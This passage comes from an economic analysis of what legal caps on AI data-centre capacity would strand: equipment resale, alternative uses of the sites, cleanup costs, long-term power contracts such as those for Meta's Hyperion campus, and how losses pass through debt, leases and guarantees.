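Removal, testing and buyers' caution would reduce that, and owners of the newest campuses bought their equipment after most of the increase. Very large transformers are also harder to sell than small ones, because manufacturers build them for particular voltages and they can weigh hundreds of tonnes.

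Much of this demand comes from AI itself. Newkirk and colleagues compared ways to power an AI site across the continental United States. Solar panels and batteries on a direct-current network rarely had the lowest cost per kilowatt-hour, but they were quick to build. Once the comparison included the computing an owner loses while waiting for electricity, they were the cheapest option in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas plants could arrive sooner. Buyers for whom delay is so expensive will pay well for a used turbine. A cap that removed a few hundred megawatts would hardly affect them, but one that excluded most AI capacity would put thousands of megawatts of equipment on sale and remove many of the buyers.

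Equipment also has a wider market than buildings. KPMG finds that prices for major electrical and mechanical equipment differ much less between regions than construction costs do, because manufacturers sell worldwide. The owner of a campus in Abilene, Texas, can therefore sell a transformer to a buyer in Ohio, but the value of the building depends on demand in Abilene.

The two tables together allow a rough estimate of the loss on capacity that can no longer house AI computers at all. If half the cost of the electrical and cooling systems is in equipment that can be moved, and the "other" costs are unrecoverable, the owner could recover about $2.5 million to $4.9 million of the $12.6 million spent per megawatt. The loss would be $8 million to $10 million per megawatt, before allowing for age. The owner would lose a smaller share of what it spent on any turbines, batteries and fuel cells it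 owns on site.

An owner slightly over a limit would lose much less, because most of the halls would stay in service and spare chillers and transformers could serve as backups.

### Uses that a cap might leave

A cap on AI computing might still permit ordinary cloud computing, such as web hosting and company databases. Demand for space is strong, and Area Development reports historically low vacancy in the main American markets and waits of two to four years for a grid connection. But AI halls are poorly suited to ordinary servers because they have too few rack positions for the power they supply. A rack of ordinary servers draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, so it would take at least 10,000 racks to use 100 megawatts. A 100-megawatt AI hall has room for about 830 racks at 120 kilowatts each. If the owner put a 10-kilowatt rack in every position, the hall would use about 8% of its power.

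Ordinary servers also need cold air, and a hall designed for liquid cooling may not move enough of it. New Carlisle is a partial exception because Amazon already cools its buildings there with air. The capacity there is therefore less tied to AI, although floor space would still limit how many ordinary servers could fit.

Running finished models is a much better fit because it needs no rebuilding. But this use is available only if the rule limits training specifically, because a cap on a site's power or processing speed applies to the chips whatever they are doing.

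Distance from customers could reduce the income from this use. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that training can happen far from users, while many services that answer them in real time work better near cities. Manzi, Georges and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, see the same problem for large custom-built sites in secondary locations. Distance is probably less of a problem for chatbots and long tasks, because a signal takes about 30 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, while a model often takes several seconds to write an answer. It matters more for uses such as live speech or controlling machines.

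Other industries that use large amounts of power, such as aluminium smelting, electric steelmaking, hydrogen production and bitcoin mining, might want the grid connection, because a finished one could save them years. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) reports a sharply widening gap in land values between sites with and without power. Most of these industries would want only the land, the substation and perhaps the water supply, so the halls would be worth little to them or would be in the way. They also need cheap electricity, and a smelter needs workers and good freight links. Bitcoin mines have the fewest other requirements and can operate in remote places, but they would probably pay less per megawatt than an AI company, since miners have been converting their own sites to AI.

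The remaining option is to sell electricity. An owner with its own gas turbines could export power to the grid if it has permission and a line able to carry it. New generators, like new customers, have to queue for a grid connection, and Newkirk and colleagues put some of those waits at more than five years. A campus that runs entirely on its own supply may have no line to the grid. The direct-current designs that Newkirk and colleagues favour save money partly by leaving out inverters, which turn direct current into the alternating current the grid uses, so their owners would have to buy inverters before selling any power.

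Exporting power may not earn much either. Suppose a turbine runs 60% of the time and makes $20 per megawatt-hour after fuel and upkeep. It earns about $105,000 per megawatt a year. Over 20 years, discounted at 9%, those earnings are worth $0.96 million per megawatt. A gas plant costs $1 million to $3 million per megawatt, so while turbines are scarce, the owner would often do better to sell the turbine.

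### Sites that have changed use

Most known conversions have been into data centres.

| Site | Earlier use | Later use | Scale or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamina, Finland | paper mill | Google data centre | Google paid about €40m for the mill in 2009 |
| Massena, New York | aluminium smelter | bitcoin mine | hundreds of megawatts available |
| Memphis, Tennessee | Electrolux factory | Colossus 1 | 100,000 chips running in 122 days |
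| Helios, Texas | bitcoin mine | AI data centre | $65m purchase, then about $1.75bn for the first 133 MW |
| Lake Mariner, New York | coal plant, then bitcoin mine | AI data centre | $3.2bn of debt for 378 MW |

The new owners mostly wanted power, water or a large roof they could use immediately. Google reused the paper mill's seawater tunnel for cooling. The grid connection at Lake Mariner has outlasted two earlier businesses.

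Little of a bitcoin mine besides its site and power supply carries over to an AI data centre, because miners had cheap sheds with simple air cooling and AI companies needed new halls. At Helios, Galaxy Digital paid $65 million for a working mine and then raised about $13 million per megawatt to convert the first part, slightly more than Epoch AI's figure for a new facility. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five projects that will house Anthropic's computers, three of them sponsored by bitcoin-mining companies (TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8). Debt alone ranges from $7.7 million to $13.3 million per megawatt across the five. At Lake Mariner it is $8.5 million, even though TeraWulf already had a site with power.

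Mobile gas turbines are among the easiest parts of a campus to remove. The owner of Colossus 1 in Memphis brought them in because the factory's grid supply was too small, and began removing some of them in 2025 after a new substation started up.

Conversions out of data centres are much rarer than conversions into them. Manzi and colleagues have seen factories and even offices become data centres, but few data centres put to another use, and they expect remote locations to keep such conversions rare. When demand collapsed after the dot-com boom, vacancy reached 50 to 70% in places such as Northern Virginia, Dallas and Silicon Valley, and values crashed. These places are now among the industry's most sought-after locations, so an empty data centre can recover if demand returns. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the optical fibre laid in the same period, which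 proved useful after many of its original investors had lost money.

A cap makes this kind of recovery less likely. In 2002, an owner could keep a building in repair and wait for the same sort of customer to come back. Many abandoned data centres sat for long periods with only a few guards and maintenance workers, according to Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers*. Under a permanent cap, that customer may never be allowed to use capacity above the limit again.

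### Buildings that would go out of date anyway

A hall will lose some of its value even without a cap. Foxconn's figures for Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation imply about 281 kilowatts of site power per rack, compared with 169 in Bernstein's estimate for GB200 racks. A hall built for the older racks might need wider pipes, more pumps and heavier busbars (the metal bars that carry current to the racks). It might also need a different electrical layout if the industry moves from alternating to direct current inside the hall. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that changes in power density and cooling can make existing facilities costly to upgrade, and that their useful lives may be much shorter than the periods over which owners financed them.

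An estimate that starts from original cost has to subtract this loss, because the cap did not cause it. Suppose the pipework and busbars in a hall cost $3 million per megawatt and could last 20 years, but the owner would have replaced them after five, when the next set of racks was installed. A cap takes effect after two years.

| Assumed life | Calculation | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $3m × 18/20 | $2.7m |
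| 5 years | $3m × 3/5 | $1.8m |

The cap can strand at most $1.8 million of this equipment. The other $0.9 million would have gone at the next upgrade.

If the analyst values the hall by its expected earnings and the forecast already includes the cost of the upgrade, making the deduction again would understate the loss. The deduction also applies only to the parts that an upgrade would replace. The transformers, shell and grid connection would mostly stay, and an owner might fill an old hall with less demanding chips instead of rebuilding it.

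Epoch AI assumes that liquid cooling adds 7 to 10%, or roughly $1 million per megawatt, to the cost of a new building. Converting a finished hall back to air cooling could cost more than that, because the contractor would have to work around everything already installed.

### Clearing a site

An unusable campus can become a liability, with diesel tanks, batteries and coolant to remove and large buildings to demolish. Demolishing large industrial buildings costs roughly $5 to $20 per square foot, so clearing Abilene's eight buildings, which cover about four million square feet, would cost $20 million to $80 million before any income from scrap. That is less than 1% of the roughly $10 billion that the site's buildings, cooling and power equipment cost at Epoch AI's rate. Hazardous waste could raise the bill, and even $20 million would be a large expense for a rural county.

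Only part of the clearance cost belongs in an estimate of stranded value, since the buildings would have to come down eventually. If clearance costs $50 million now and would otherwise happen 20 years later, the later cost has a present value of about $13 million at a 7% discount rate, so the cap adds about $37 million. A site that stays open below the limit may not need clearance.

Few American laws specify who must pay to clean up a closed data centre. Neuman (2026), in *Who will clean up when AI data centers become obsolete?*, reports that experts and local communities worry that developers could go bankrupt before the cleanup is finished. In other industries, operators often have to provide the money in advance. Oil and gas companies, for example, generally post a bond before they drill, which the regulator can use if they leave without cleaning up. In *After the Servers Go Dark*, Hamilton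 (2026) suggests that towns considering a data centre learn from those that host nuclear plants, whose operators must set money aside for closure.

A few local governments in Pennsylvania have started to set rules for decommissioning data centres. Susquehanna County requires owners to dismantle a data centre within twelve months of the end of its useful life, and to post a bond for the work. The order covers hazardous materials, cabling and electrical components. Smithfield Township has adopted its own requirements. Columbia Law School argues that states could go further and make every new owner of a site renew the bond, so that the public would not have to pay if the site were sold to a financially weaker company. It expects such rules to survive a claim that they single out data centres unfairly.

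Governments could also take over an abandoned site and reuse its grid connection, as some have done with closed coal plants that now host batteries or connect solar and wind farms. That would keep the most transferable part of the campus in use, but someone would still have to pay to remove the data halls.

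## Power contracts and grid works built for one customer

A cap can shut half a campus in a day, but the owner's electricity contracts may run for another ten or fifteen years. Utilities ask for these long contracts because they build power plants, lines and substations for a single customer and need years of payments to recover the cost. After a cap, the campus owner, the utility's shareholders or its other customers must still pay for that equipment.

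A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy a generator's output, usually on price terms agreed in advance. Many PPAs are take-or-pay, so the buyer pays for a minimum quantity even if it uses less. A campus that buys from its local utility usually pays under a tariff, a published schedule of prices and conditions that a regulator approves. Tariffs for very large users now often include a minimum charge that works like take-or-pay. They may also require collateral, which the utility can claim if the customer stops paying, and a fee for leaving early.

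### Tariffs for large customers

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* took effect in July 2025 and covers new data centres of 25 megawatts or more. Each customer agrees to a contract capacity, the most power it expects to draw. It can take up to four years to reach that level and then commits to eight more years. A large campus pays each month for at least 85% of its contract capacity, even if it draws much less. A customer that lacks either a strong credit rating or ample cash must put up collateral or a guarantee worth half of the contract's total minimum charges.

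The tariff also requires a customer that cancels before service begins, or delays it by more than a year, to reimburse AEP Ohio for everything the utility has spent on the connection. Data centres that already had contracts in July 2025 are exempt for now, though a pending rate case could change that. Many existing campuses therefore still have older and possibly looser terms.

Ohio's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), called AEP Ohio's tariff a "well-balanced package" that protects other customers. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that it could drive data centres to other states. AEP Ohio owns power lines but not power plants, and customers buy their electricity separately, so the tariff mainly protects investment in transmission. According to Power Magazine, the company must record any exit fees as money owed to customers, so it can't keep them as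 extra profit.

Dominion Energy both generates and delivers power in Virginia, and it sets a different minimum charge for each. In November 2025 the state regulator approved a new rate class, starting in 2027, for users of 25 megawatts or more. These customers sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity, but at least 60% of their contracted generation. The lower minimum for generation makes sense because a utility can sell spare electricity more easily than spare capacity on a local line.

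Contracts for renewable power can be much easier to leave. Entergy Louisiana offers large industrial customers a rider (an optional addition to the main tariff) that lets them subscribe to solar farms for 10, 15 or 20 years. The utility's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) includes a revised version for Meta, which plans to subscribe to 1,500 megawatts. A subscriber can leave free of charge with two years' notice. Without notice, it owes two years of subscription fees or the fees for the rest of the term, whichever is less.

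### A 1,000-megawatt contract under a 500-megawatt cap

Suppose a campus has a 1,000-megawatt contract on AEP Ohio's terms and has just finished its four-year build-up when a law caps it at 500 megawatts. Both figures are for facility power, since the meter also counts cooling. The campus then pays each month for capacity it may not use:

unused capacity billed = 85% × 1,000 − 500 = 350 megawatts

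The first 15% of any reduction adds nothing to this figure, so a campus capped at 850 megawatts would owe nothing for unused capacity.

The cost depends on what the minimum charge covers. Suppose transmission and distribution cost $100,000 per megawatt a year. If the utility also builds power plants for the campus, it has to recover their cost too. Entergy Louisiana's newest planned gas plants cost about $2.45 million per megawatt, or about $230,000 a year if repaid over 20 years at 7% interest. A charge covering both the grid and the plants would be about $330,000 per megawatt a year.

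| | Unused capacity billed | Wires only, per year | Wires and plants, per year | Wires and plants, over 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other customer takes the capacity | 350 MW | $35m | $116m | $924m |
| Another customer takes 250 MW | 137.5 MW | $14m | $45m | $363m |

The payments last eight years because eight years remain on the contract. AEP Ohio's exit clause would not shorten them. After a four-year build-up, a customer can first leave at the end of year nine, for a fee equal to three years of minimum charges, which is the same amount it would owe by staying through year twelve. Leaving would also end service to the 500 megawatts still running.

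The second row uses a different clause, which lets a customer ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to 25% of its contract capacity to another data centre. Transferring the full 25% would reduce the contract to 750 megawatts and the minimum to 637.5. The new customer must provide its own collateral and pay for any equipment the transfer requires. Both companies must also confirm that no other payments were made, so the campus owner can avoid part of the charge but can't profit from a shortage of grid capacity.

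Under Dominion's percentages, the same campus would pay for 350 megawatts of unused wire capacity but only 100 megawatts of unused generation. The yearly cost would be $58 million instead of $116 million.

Even the highest of these sums is small compared with the cost of the computers. Five hundred megawatts of facility power supports roughly 360 to 420 megawatts of computing equipment. At Epoch AI's rate, that equipment and its buildings would have cost $14 billion to $16 billion. Eight years of payments at $116 million a year are worth about $690 million today at a 7% discount rate, or around 5% of that cost.

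### Nuclear contracts and the resale of power

The buyer under a PPA may be able to resell electricity it can't use, in which case its loss depends on the price:

yearly loss = unused megawatt-hours × (contract price − resale price)

If the campus in the example had to buy 850 megawatts around the clock at $80 per megawatt-hour and could use only 500 megawatts, it would have about 3.07 million megawatt-hours a year to sell.

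| Resale price per MWh | Yearly result for the campus owner |
|---|---|
| $100 | gain of $61m |
| $80 | no loss |
| $60 | loss of $61m |
| $40 | loss of $123m |
| $20 | loss of $184m |

Amazon's power contract with Talen Energy does not depend entirely on one site. In June 2025 Talen agreed to supply up to 1,920 megawatts from its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania until 2042, for about $18 billion in total. Amazon had originally planned to connect a campus directly to the plant. Under the revised deal, the power travels over the grid, and Talen can deliver it to other Amazon sites in the state. If a law capped the campus beside the plant, Amazon could use the power at smaller sites as it built them.

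Microsoft's agreement with Constellation Energy is even less tied to a single campus. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the Crane plant, a closed 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island, for 20 years after it restarts. The electricity goes into the regional grid, and Microsoft counts it against its data centres' consumption across the region. If one of those data centres were capped, other customers could still buy the reactor's power. The main risk to Microsoft is that the market price falls below the price it agreed to pay.

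These contracts also leave fewer years of a plant's life uncovered than the gas contracts in Louisiana do. Susquehanna opened in the 1980s, and its first reactor's licence expires in 2042, the year Amazon's contract ends. The licence could be extended, but nobody has built a new reactor that depends on decades of payments from Amazon.

### The gas plants for Hyperion

Entergy Louisiana is building three gas plants for Meta's Hyperion campus in rural Richland Parish and wants to build seven more for a second data centre beside it. At 754 megawatts each, the ten plants could supply 7,540 megawatts, about six times New Orleans' peak demand, according to *Meta Hides Data Center Info* (Arbaje, 2026). Meta expects its computers in Richland Parish to draw about 5,000 megawatts at their peak.

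| | First data centre | Second data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants | 3 (2,262 MW) | 7 (5,278 MW) |
| Estimated cost of plants | $3.2bn at first | $12.9bn |
| Length of Meta's contract | 15 years | 20 years |
| Life of plants | about 30 years | 20 years for four and 32 for three, in the accounts |
| Status in early December 2026 | approved August 2025 | vote due 16 December |

The cost of the first three plants and their transmission works has already risen from $3.96 billion to $4.42 billion, according to Burgess (2026), an energy consultant who testified for two groups critical of the second project. The newer plants cost $2.45 million per megawatt, compared with about $1.4 million in the original estimate for the first three.

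If a law capped all of Hyperion at one gigawatt of IT power, the campus would need at most about 1,400 megawatts from the grid. The first three plants would then have roughly 860 megawatts to spare, slightly more than one plant's output. All ten would have more than 6,000 megawatts to spare, although a utility keeps some of its capacity in reserve.

How much spending Entergy could avoid therefore depends on the date of the cap. The seven newer plants are due to start running between 2030 and 2031. If the cap came before construction began, Entergy could avoid most of the $12.9 billion, though not deposits and cancellation charges on turbines and other equipment. If it came in 2032, all of the money would already have been spent.

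While the second contract runs, Meta would owe a minimum monthly charge that covers the plants' fixed yearly costs, including interest, taxes and a return for Entergy's shareholders. A cap would not by itself end that obligation. But the charge does not cover fuel, major maintenance or the fees that reserve space on gas pipelines. Entergy spreads those costs across all its customers according to how much electricity they use. If Meta used half as much power, the plants would burn less gas, but the pipeline fees would stay the same and other customers would pay a larger share of them.

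Meta can also reduce its contracted power, according to Arbaje. Entergy redacted most of the conditions in its public filings, so outsiders can't tell whether a legal cap would let Meta lower its minimum charge, or by how much.

### Who pays when Meta's contract ends

The plants for the second data centre will not be fully paid off when Meta's 20-year contract ends in 2048. By then, the four plants in Richland Parish will have used about 18 of their 20 accounting years, and the three in Pointe Coupee Parish about 17 of their 32:

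$7.1 billion × 2/20 + $5.8 billion × 15/32 = $3.4 billion

Arbaje gets the same figure from Entergy's estimate that the plants and two batteries will be about 75% depreciated by then. Burgess proposes that other customers pay no more than $2 billion of what remains and describes this as an equal split with Entergy, which implies a total of about $4 billion.

In a reply to a newspaper, Entergy (2026) said that Meta "covers its own costs, and then some". It calculates that the second project will bring other customers $30.4 billion in benefits over 20 years and cost them $28.5 billion. The net gain is about $2 billion if Meta renews its contract and $991 million if it doesn't. Burgess points out that the smaller figure is about 3.5% of the costs, so a modest overrun would eliminate it. Entergy did not test what would happen if Meta used less power than planned, as it would under a cap.

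The staff of the Louisiana Public Service Commission accepted the first project with conditions. Their settlement with Entergy, Walmart and two environmental and renewable-energy groups treats the three plants as serving all of Entergy's customers. Entergy had expected to need four other gas plants between 2041 and 2044. Meta's first contract ends at about that time, so the plants built for Meta could take their place. If Meta leaves early, Entergy must try to get the most value from the spare capacity and ask the Commission how to use Meta's termination fee.

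The economic case for this view is reasonable. If the first three plants cost $3.2 billion and last 30 years, about $1.6 billion would remain unpaid after 15 years under equal yearly depreciation. Building the same capacity new would cost $5.5 billion at the price of Entergy's latest plants, so customers who needed the power would be getting half-used plants cheaply.

The argument is weaker if a cap comes early. A cap in 2030 would free the capacity more than a decade before Entergy expected to need replacements. The seven additional plants make the problem larger, because an earlier plan to build four plants in the 2040s doesn't justify keeping all ten.

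Critics also object that no one has to buy the power after 2041. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn’t Want Louisianans to Know* argues that Meta will cover a "substantial portion" of the first plants' cost only if it signs a second 15-year contract. News From The States reported that Entergy claimed the right to change its contract with Meta without the Commission's permission. The settlement requires Entergy to report any material change within 30 days, but the Commission did not approve the contract itself.

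If Meta ended the second contract early, it would owe a fee meant to cover Entergy's unrecovered costs, but the fee would exclude any plant that Entergy chose to keep. Entergy could then ask the Commission to let it charge other customers for the rest of that plant's cost. Burgess thinks Entergy has an incentive to do this because its shareholders earn a return on plants it owns. Entergy replies that spare capacity has value because it can sell the power or delay other construction. Burgess wants the Commission to rule now that other customers would pay nothing for such a plant until 2048.

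Other customers could also start paying for some effects of Meta's demand long before its contracts end. Entergy wants to buy Cottonwood, a 1,263-megawatt gas plant in Texas, partly because it expects to run short of power. In *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal*, Mckendry (2026) reports that a consultant for the Commission's staff called Meta's demand a principal driver of the near-term shortage. Under a proposed settlement filed in December 2026, Meta would contribute $331 million, and Cottonwood would add $3.60 a month to a typical household's bill in the first year instead of $7.27. The consultant expects Entergy to have surplus capacity in its first years of owning the plant even without a cap.

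### When spare power has no buyer

Power often loses less value than any other part of a campus, because so many other customers are waiting for it. The Buckeye Institute cites estimates, based on signed agreements, that data centre demand in Ohio could grow from about 600 megawatts to as much as 3.7 gigawatts by 2030. If a cap freed 250 megawatts there, another data centre might take it quickly. Louisiana also has growing demand from gas export terminals, steelworks and chemical plants.

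If Meta's Hyperion campus were capped, much of the capacity of its local grid connections would have no use unless another very large user moved to Richland Parish. For the first data centre, Meta is paying for six substations on its own land, eight lines between them and the main substation, and two 30-mile high-voltage lines. For the second, it would pay for nine switching stations and about 90 miles of high-voltage line, among other works. Entergy's other customers don't pay for this equipment, so most of the loss from a cap would fall on Meta.

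Lines that strengthen the wider grid are easier to reuse. Entergy plans a 150-mile, $1.4 billion line for the second project and would recover the cost through Meta's minimum charge and general rates. The line could also carry power for other customers, but it might be larger than they need, which would leave the unused capacity stranded.

A campus with no grid connection can't sell spare power, and capping many connected campuses at once could flood the local market with it. Entergy values its future surplus at the cost of building a new gas turbine. Burgess objects that if demand from data centres falls across the region, other utilities will have a surplus too, and the spare capacity could be worth little or nothing. If Entergy built all ten plants, a one-gigawatt cap at Hyperion would free 6,000 megawatts, almost five times the capacity of Cottonwood. Ordinary demand growth in Louisiana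 might take many years to absorb that much.

AEP Ohio's transfer clause has a similar weakness, because only another data centre under the same tariff can take over the capacity. A one-gigawatt cap would still leave many eligible buyers, but a 10-megawatt cap would leave none, since the tariff applies only to data centres of at least 25 megawatts.

### Whether a cap would excuse the customer from paying

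A campus owner might argue that it need not pay for power the government has forbidden it to use. The owner would usually rely on a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from carrying out the contract. Some contracts also have a change-in-law clause, which allocates the cost of a new law or requires the parties to renegotiate.

Whether a cap excuses a buyer from its power contract depends on the contract's wording. The Edison Electric Institute, an American utility trade group, publishes a widely used standard contract for wholesale electricity. Under it, a buyer can't claim force majeure on the grounds that it has lost its market or can't use or resell the power economically. A buyer whose campus was capped could reply that the law, not its finances, stopped it from using the power. But if it could still take delivery and resell the electricity,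 even at a loss, it would have difficulty showing that the cap prevented it from performing the contract.

An American court considered a similar dispute in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.* (1986). A utility had agreed to buy 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years. When cheaper electricity became available from other utilities, the state regulator ordered the utility to look for it instead of passing the cost of expensive generation on to customers. The utility tried to end the coal contract, whose force majeure clause covered government orders that prevented it from using the coal. The court ruled that the order had only made the contract unprofitable, and upheld damages of $181 million. Judge Richard Posner added that an order to close a power plant as a safety or pollution hazard would have counted as force majeure.

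A facility cap looks more like the closure order than the pricing order, at least for capacity above the limit. A buyer whose contract had a similar clause would therefore have a better case than the coal buyer did. It would probably still have to pay for the power it could lawfully use and be excused only from buying the rest.

The buyer's position is probably weaker under a tariff's minimum charge. The utility has already built the lines and perhaps the plants, and the charge pays for keeping them available. According to AEP Ohio's summary of its tariff, the customer must pay minimum charges regardless of its "choosing to curtail, reduce, suspend or terminate service". A capped campus could argue that it did not choose to curtail service because the law required it to. The utility could answer that the charge is for capacity, which it could still provide under the cap. Either side could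 take the dispute to the state regulator.

The public documents do not settle the question for Hyperion, because the public version of Burgess's testimony redacts the events that allow termination and what happens when Meta reduces its load. If Meta and Entergy had a formal dispute over the first contract, Entergy would have to notify the Commission within 30 days of resolving it or failing to resolve it.

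Excusing the campus owner from minimum charges would move the loss to the utility, which might then ask its other customers to cover it. A legislature could prevent this by stating in the law that these charges remain due after a cap takes effect. Companies signing power contracts now can also specify who bears the loss if a cap is imposed. If they don't, the buyer will find it harder to argue later that a cap was unforeseeable, because politicians and campaigners are already openly discussing limits on AI sites.

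## Who would bear the loss through debt, leases and guarantees

Companies borrowed much of the money for AI campuses, so lenders and guarantors, as well as owners, could lose money under a cap. Debt affects who would bear the loss, but the size of the loss depends on the value of the chips, buildings and power equipment. An estimate of stranded value should never add a site's debt to its cost, because the debt is a claim on those same assets.

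Suppose a campus is worth $10 billion and a cap reduces its value to $7 billion. The loss is $3 billion however the owner paid for the campus:

| How the owner paid | Owner loses | Lenders lose | Guarantor loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debt | $3bn | $0 | $0 | $3bn |
| $8bn of debt | $2bn | $1bn | $0 | $3bn |
| $8bn of debt with a guarantee | $2bn | $0 | $1bn | $3bn |

In the last two rows, the owner is an SPV that hands over the campus and pays nothing more. Adding the $8 billion of debt to the $3 billion loss would be a mistake, because the $11 billion total is more than the campus was worth before the cap. It would also be a mistake to add the interest that lenders would miss, because the $8 billion they are owed is already the present value of their future payments.

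Abilene has debt of this kind. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom* reports that the investment firm Blue Owl and JPMorgan put about $13 billion into the SPV that owns the site's buildings, $10 billion of it as debt. That money helped pay for the campus, so it overlaps with Epoch AI's $31.2 billion estimate of the site's capital cost.

A default can create new costs, such as legal fees and months in which usable chips sit idle, and these belong in the total. A low price in a forced sale is partly a gain for the buyer, so it hurts the lenders more than it hurts society.

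### Meta's guarantee at Hyperion

Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the joint venture behind Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and Meta owns 20%. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the venture raised $27 billion in bonds that mature in 2049. The bonds pay for the buildings, so this sum largely overlaps with the $27 billion of development costs that Meta (2025) announced.

The venture will repay the bonds from Meta's rent. Van Nieuwerburgh says Meta is committed to five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. But in its quarterly report for early 2026, Meta reports a firm commitment of $12.31 billion for only the first four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total.

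Four years of rent would not support a 20-year bond, so Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee. If Meta ends or declines to renew the lease on a building, and certain other conditions hold, it must pay the difference between the building's value at that time and an agreed threshold. The thresholds total about $28 billion and fall over time. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, which last until about the final renewal date in 2045. If Meta renewed then, its rent would continue until the bonds matured.

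A cap of one gigawatt of IT power would leave about half of Hyperion's planned 2,064 megawatts idle. During the first lease, Meta would probably keep paying the full rent of about $3.1 billion a year, half of it for halls it could not use. In 2033 it could give up those halls, and the guarantee would then apply.

The halls in half the campus would have cost about $13 billion to build, and their thresholds could total up to $14 billion. If the halls could no longer house AI computers, their owner might recover only 20 to 39% of that cost, based on the earlier estimate of what each part is worth in another use. Meta would then owe roughly $9 billion to $11 billion, less any fall in the thresholds since 2029.

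Renewing the lease on the halls for four more years would cost about $6 billion at the initial rent. Meta might therefore keep renting empty buildings to postpone the larger payment, especially if it expected the government to relax the cap.

Meta's shareholders would bear most of the loss on the buildings, even though Meta owns only a fifth of the venture. The bondholders would lose money if Meta could not pay, if one of the guarantee's unpublished conditions was not met, or if the thresholds fell below the remaining debt. S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta. Van Nieuwerburgh puts their yield at 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds.

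The wording of the cap would also affect how much Meta owed under the guarantee. If the law limited each chip owner separately, another AI company could rent the surplus halls, so they would keep their value and Meta might owe little. If the law limited the whole site, no AI company could use the surplus halls.

Meta puts its maximum exposure to the venture at $45.99 billion, the sum of its existing investment, its share of future construction costs, the first four years of rent and the full guarantee. This total is far more than the stranded value of the buildings, because it includes rent that pays for four years of use.

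Meta has since used the same structure at El Paso, Texas. According to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*, funds managed by BlackRock will own 80% of that venture and borrow $12.5 billion, and Meta's guarantee has a threshold of about $13 billion.

### Broadcom's promise on Anthropic's chips

At Hyperion the tenant guarantees the value of the buildings, but in a $34.5 billion deal to supply Anthropic with Google's TPU chips, the guarantor is Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google. According to Epoch AI, a special-purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.

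The debt has three classes:

| Class | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | first | yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | first | yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | after A1 and A2 | no |

After a sale, Broadcom covers any shortfall on the $30 billion of senior debt (A1 and A2), up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Class B lenders, who hold the junior debt, receive only what is left after the senior lenders are repaid.

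The worst case for the lenders is a default after the SPV has drawn all the debt and repaid none of it. If the racks then sold for 40% of the debt, all $13.8 billion from the sale would go to the senior lenders. Broadcom would owe them the other $16.2 billion, and the junior lenders would lose their whole $4.5 billion.

| Sale price as a share of the debt | Sale proceeds | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
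|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $34.5bn | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 80% | $27.6bn | $2.4bn | $0 | $4.5bn |
| 40% | $13.8bn | $16.2bn | $0 | $4.5bn |
| 0% | $0 | $29bn | $1bn | $4.5bn |

The junior lenders start to lose money once the price falls below the debt, and they lose everything at about 87% of the debt. The senior lenders are safe unless the racks sell for less than $1 billion or Broadcom fails to pay.

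This case can't quite happen, because the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027, and Anthropic will be paying rent in the meantime. In an alternative case where the racks cost $34.5 billion and Anthropic repays a fifth of the debt each year, the SPV would owe $20.7 billion after two years. If the chips lost 30% of their value each year and sold at a further 23% discount, as in the earlier resale estimates, they would raise $13 billion, leaving a shortfall of $7.7 billion.

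A cap would not by itself trigger Broadcom's promise. Anthropic would still owe rent on racks it had to switch off, and it could keep paying if the rest of its business earned enough. It could also move the racks to a smaller site if the lease allowed that.

Many caps would not affect these racks. Anthropic plans to house its TPUs at five data centres with 168 to 430 megawatts of IT power each, so all five would comply with a cap of 500 megawatts. A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents per site, or roughly 90 megawatts, would rule out about two thirds of their combined 1,428 megawatts.

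The buildings have a separate $15.2 billion of debt. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them for Anthropic's use, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner in New York, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. Google's promise takes effect for each lease only when that lease begins. If a cap stopped construction before then, the lenders would have to rely on the developer, TeraWulf, which has promised to fund completion.

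Chicago Booth points out that Broadcom's own credit depends on selling AI chips, so its guarantee is weakest in the conditions most likely to trigger it. The insurers that guaranteed mortgage securities before 2008 had the same problem. A cap low enough to flood the market with used chips would probably also reduce Broadcom's sales of new ones.

### CoreWeave's loans and the contracts behind them

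CoreWeave, which rents out chips, borrows separately for each group of customer contracts. A lender advances money as the equipment arrives and takes the chips and the contracts as security. Each deal's cash pays that deal's loan first (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*). The parent company owes the other debts, including unsecured bonds.

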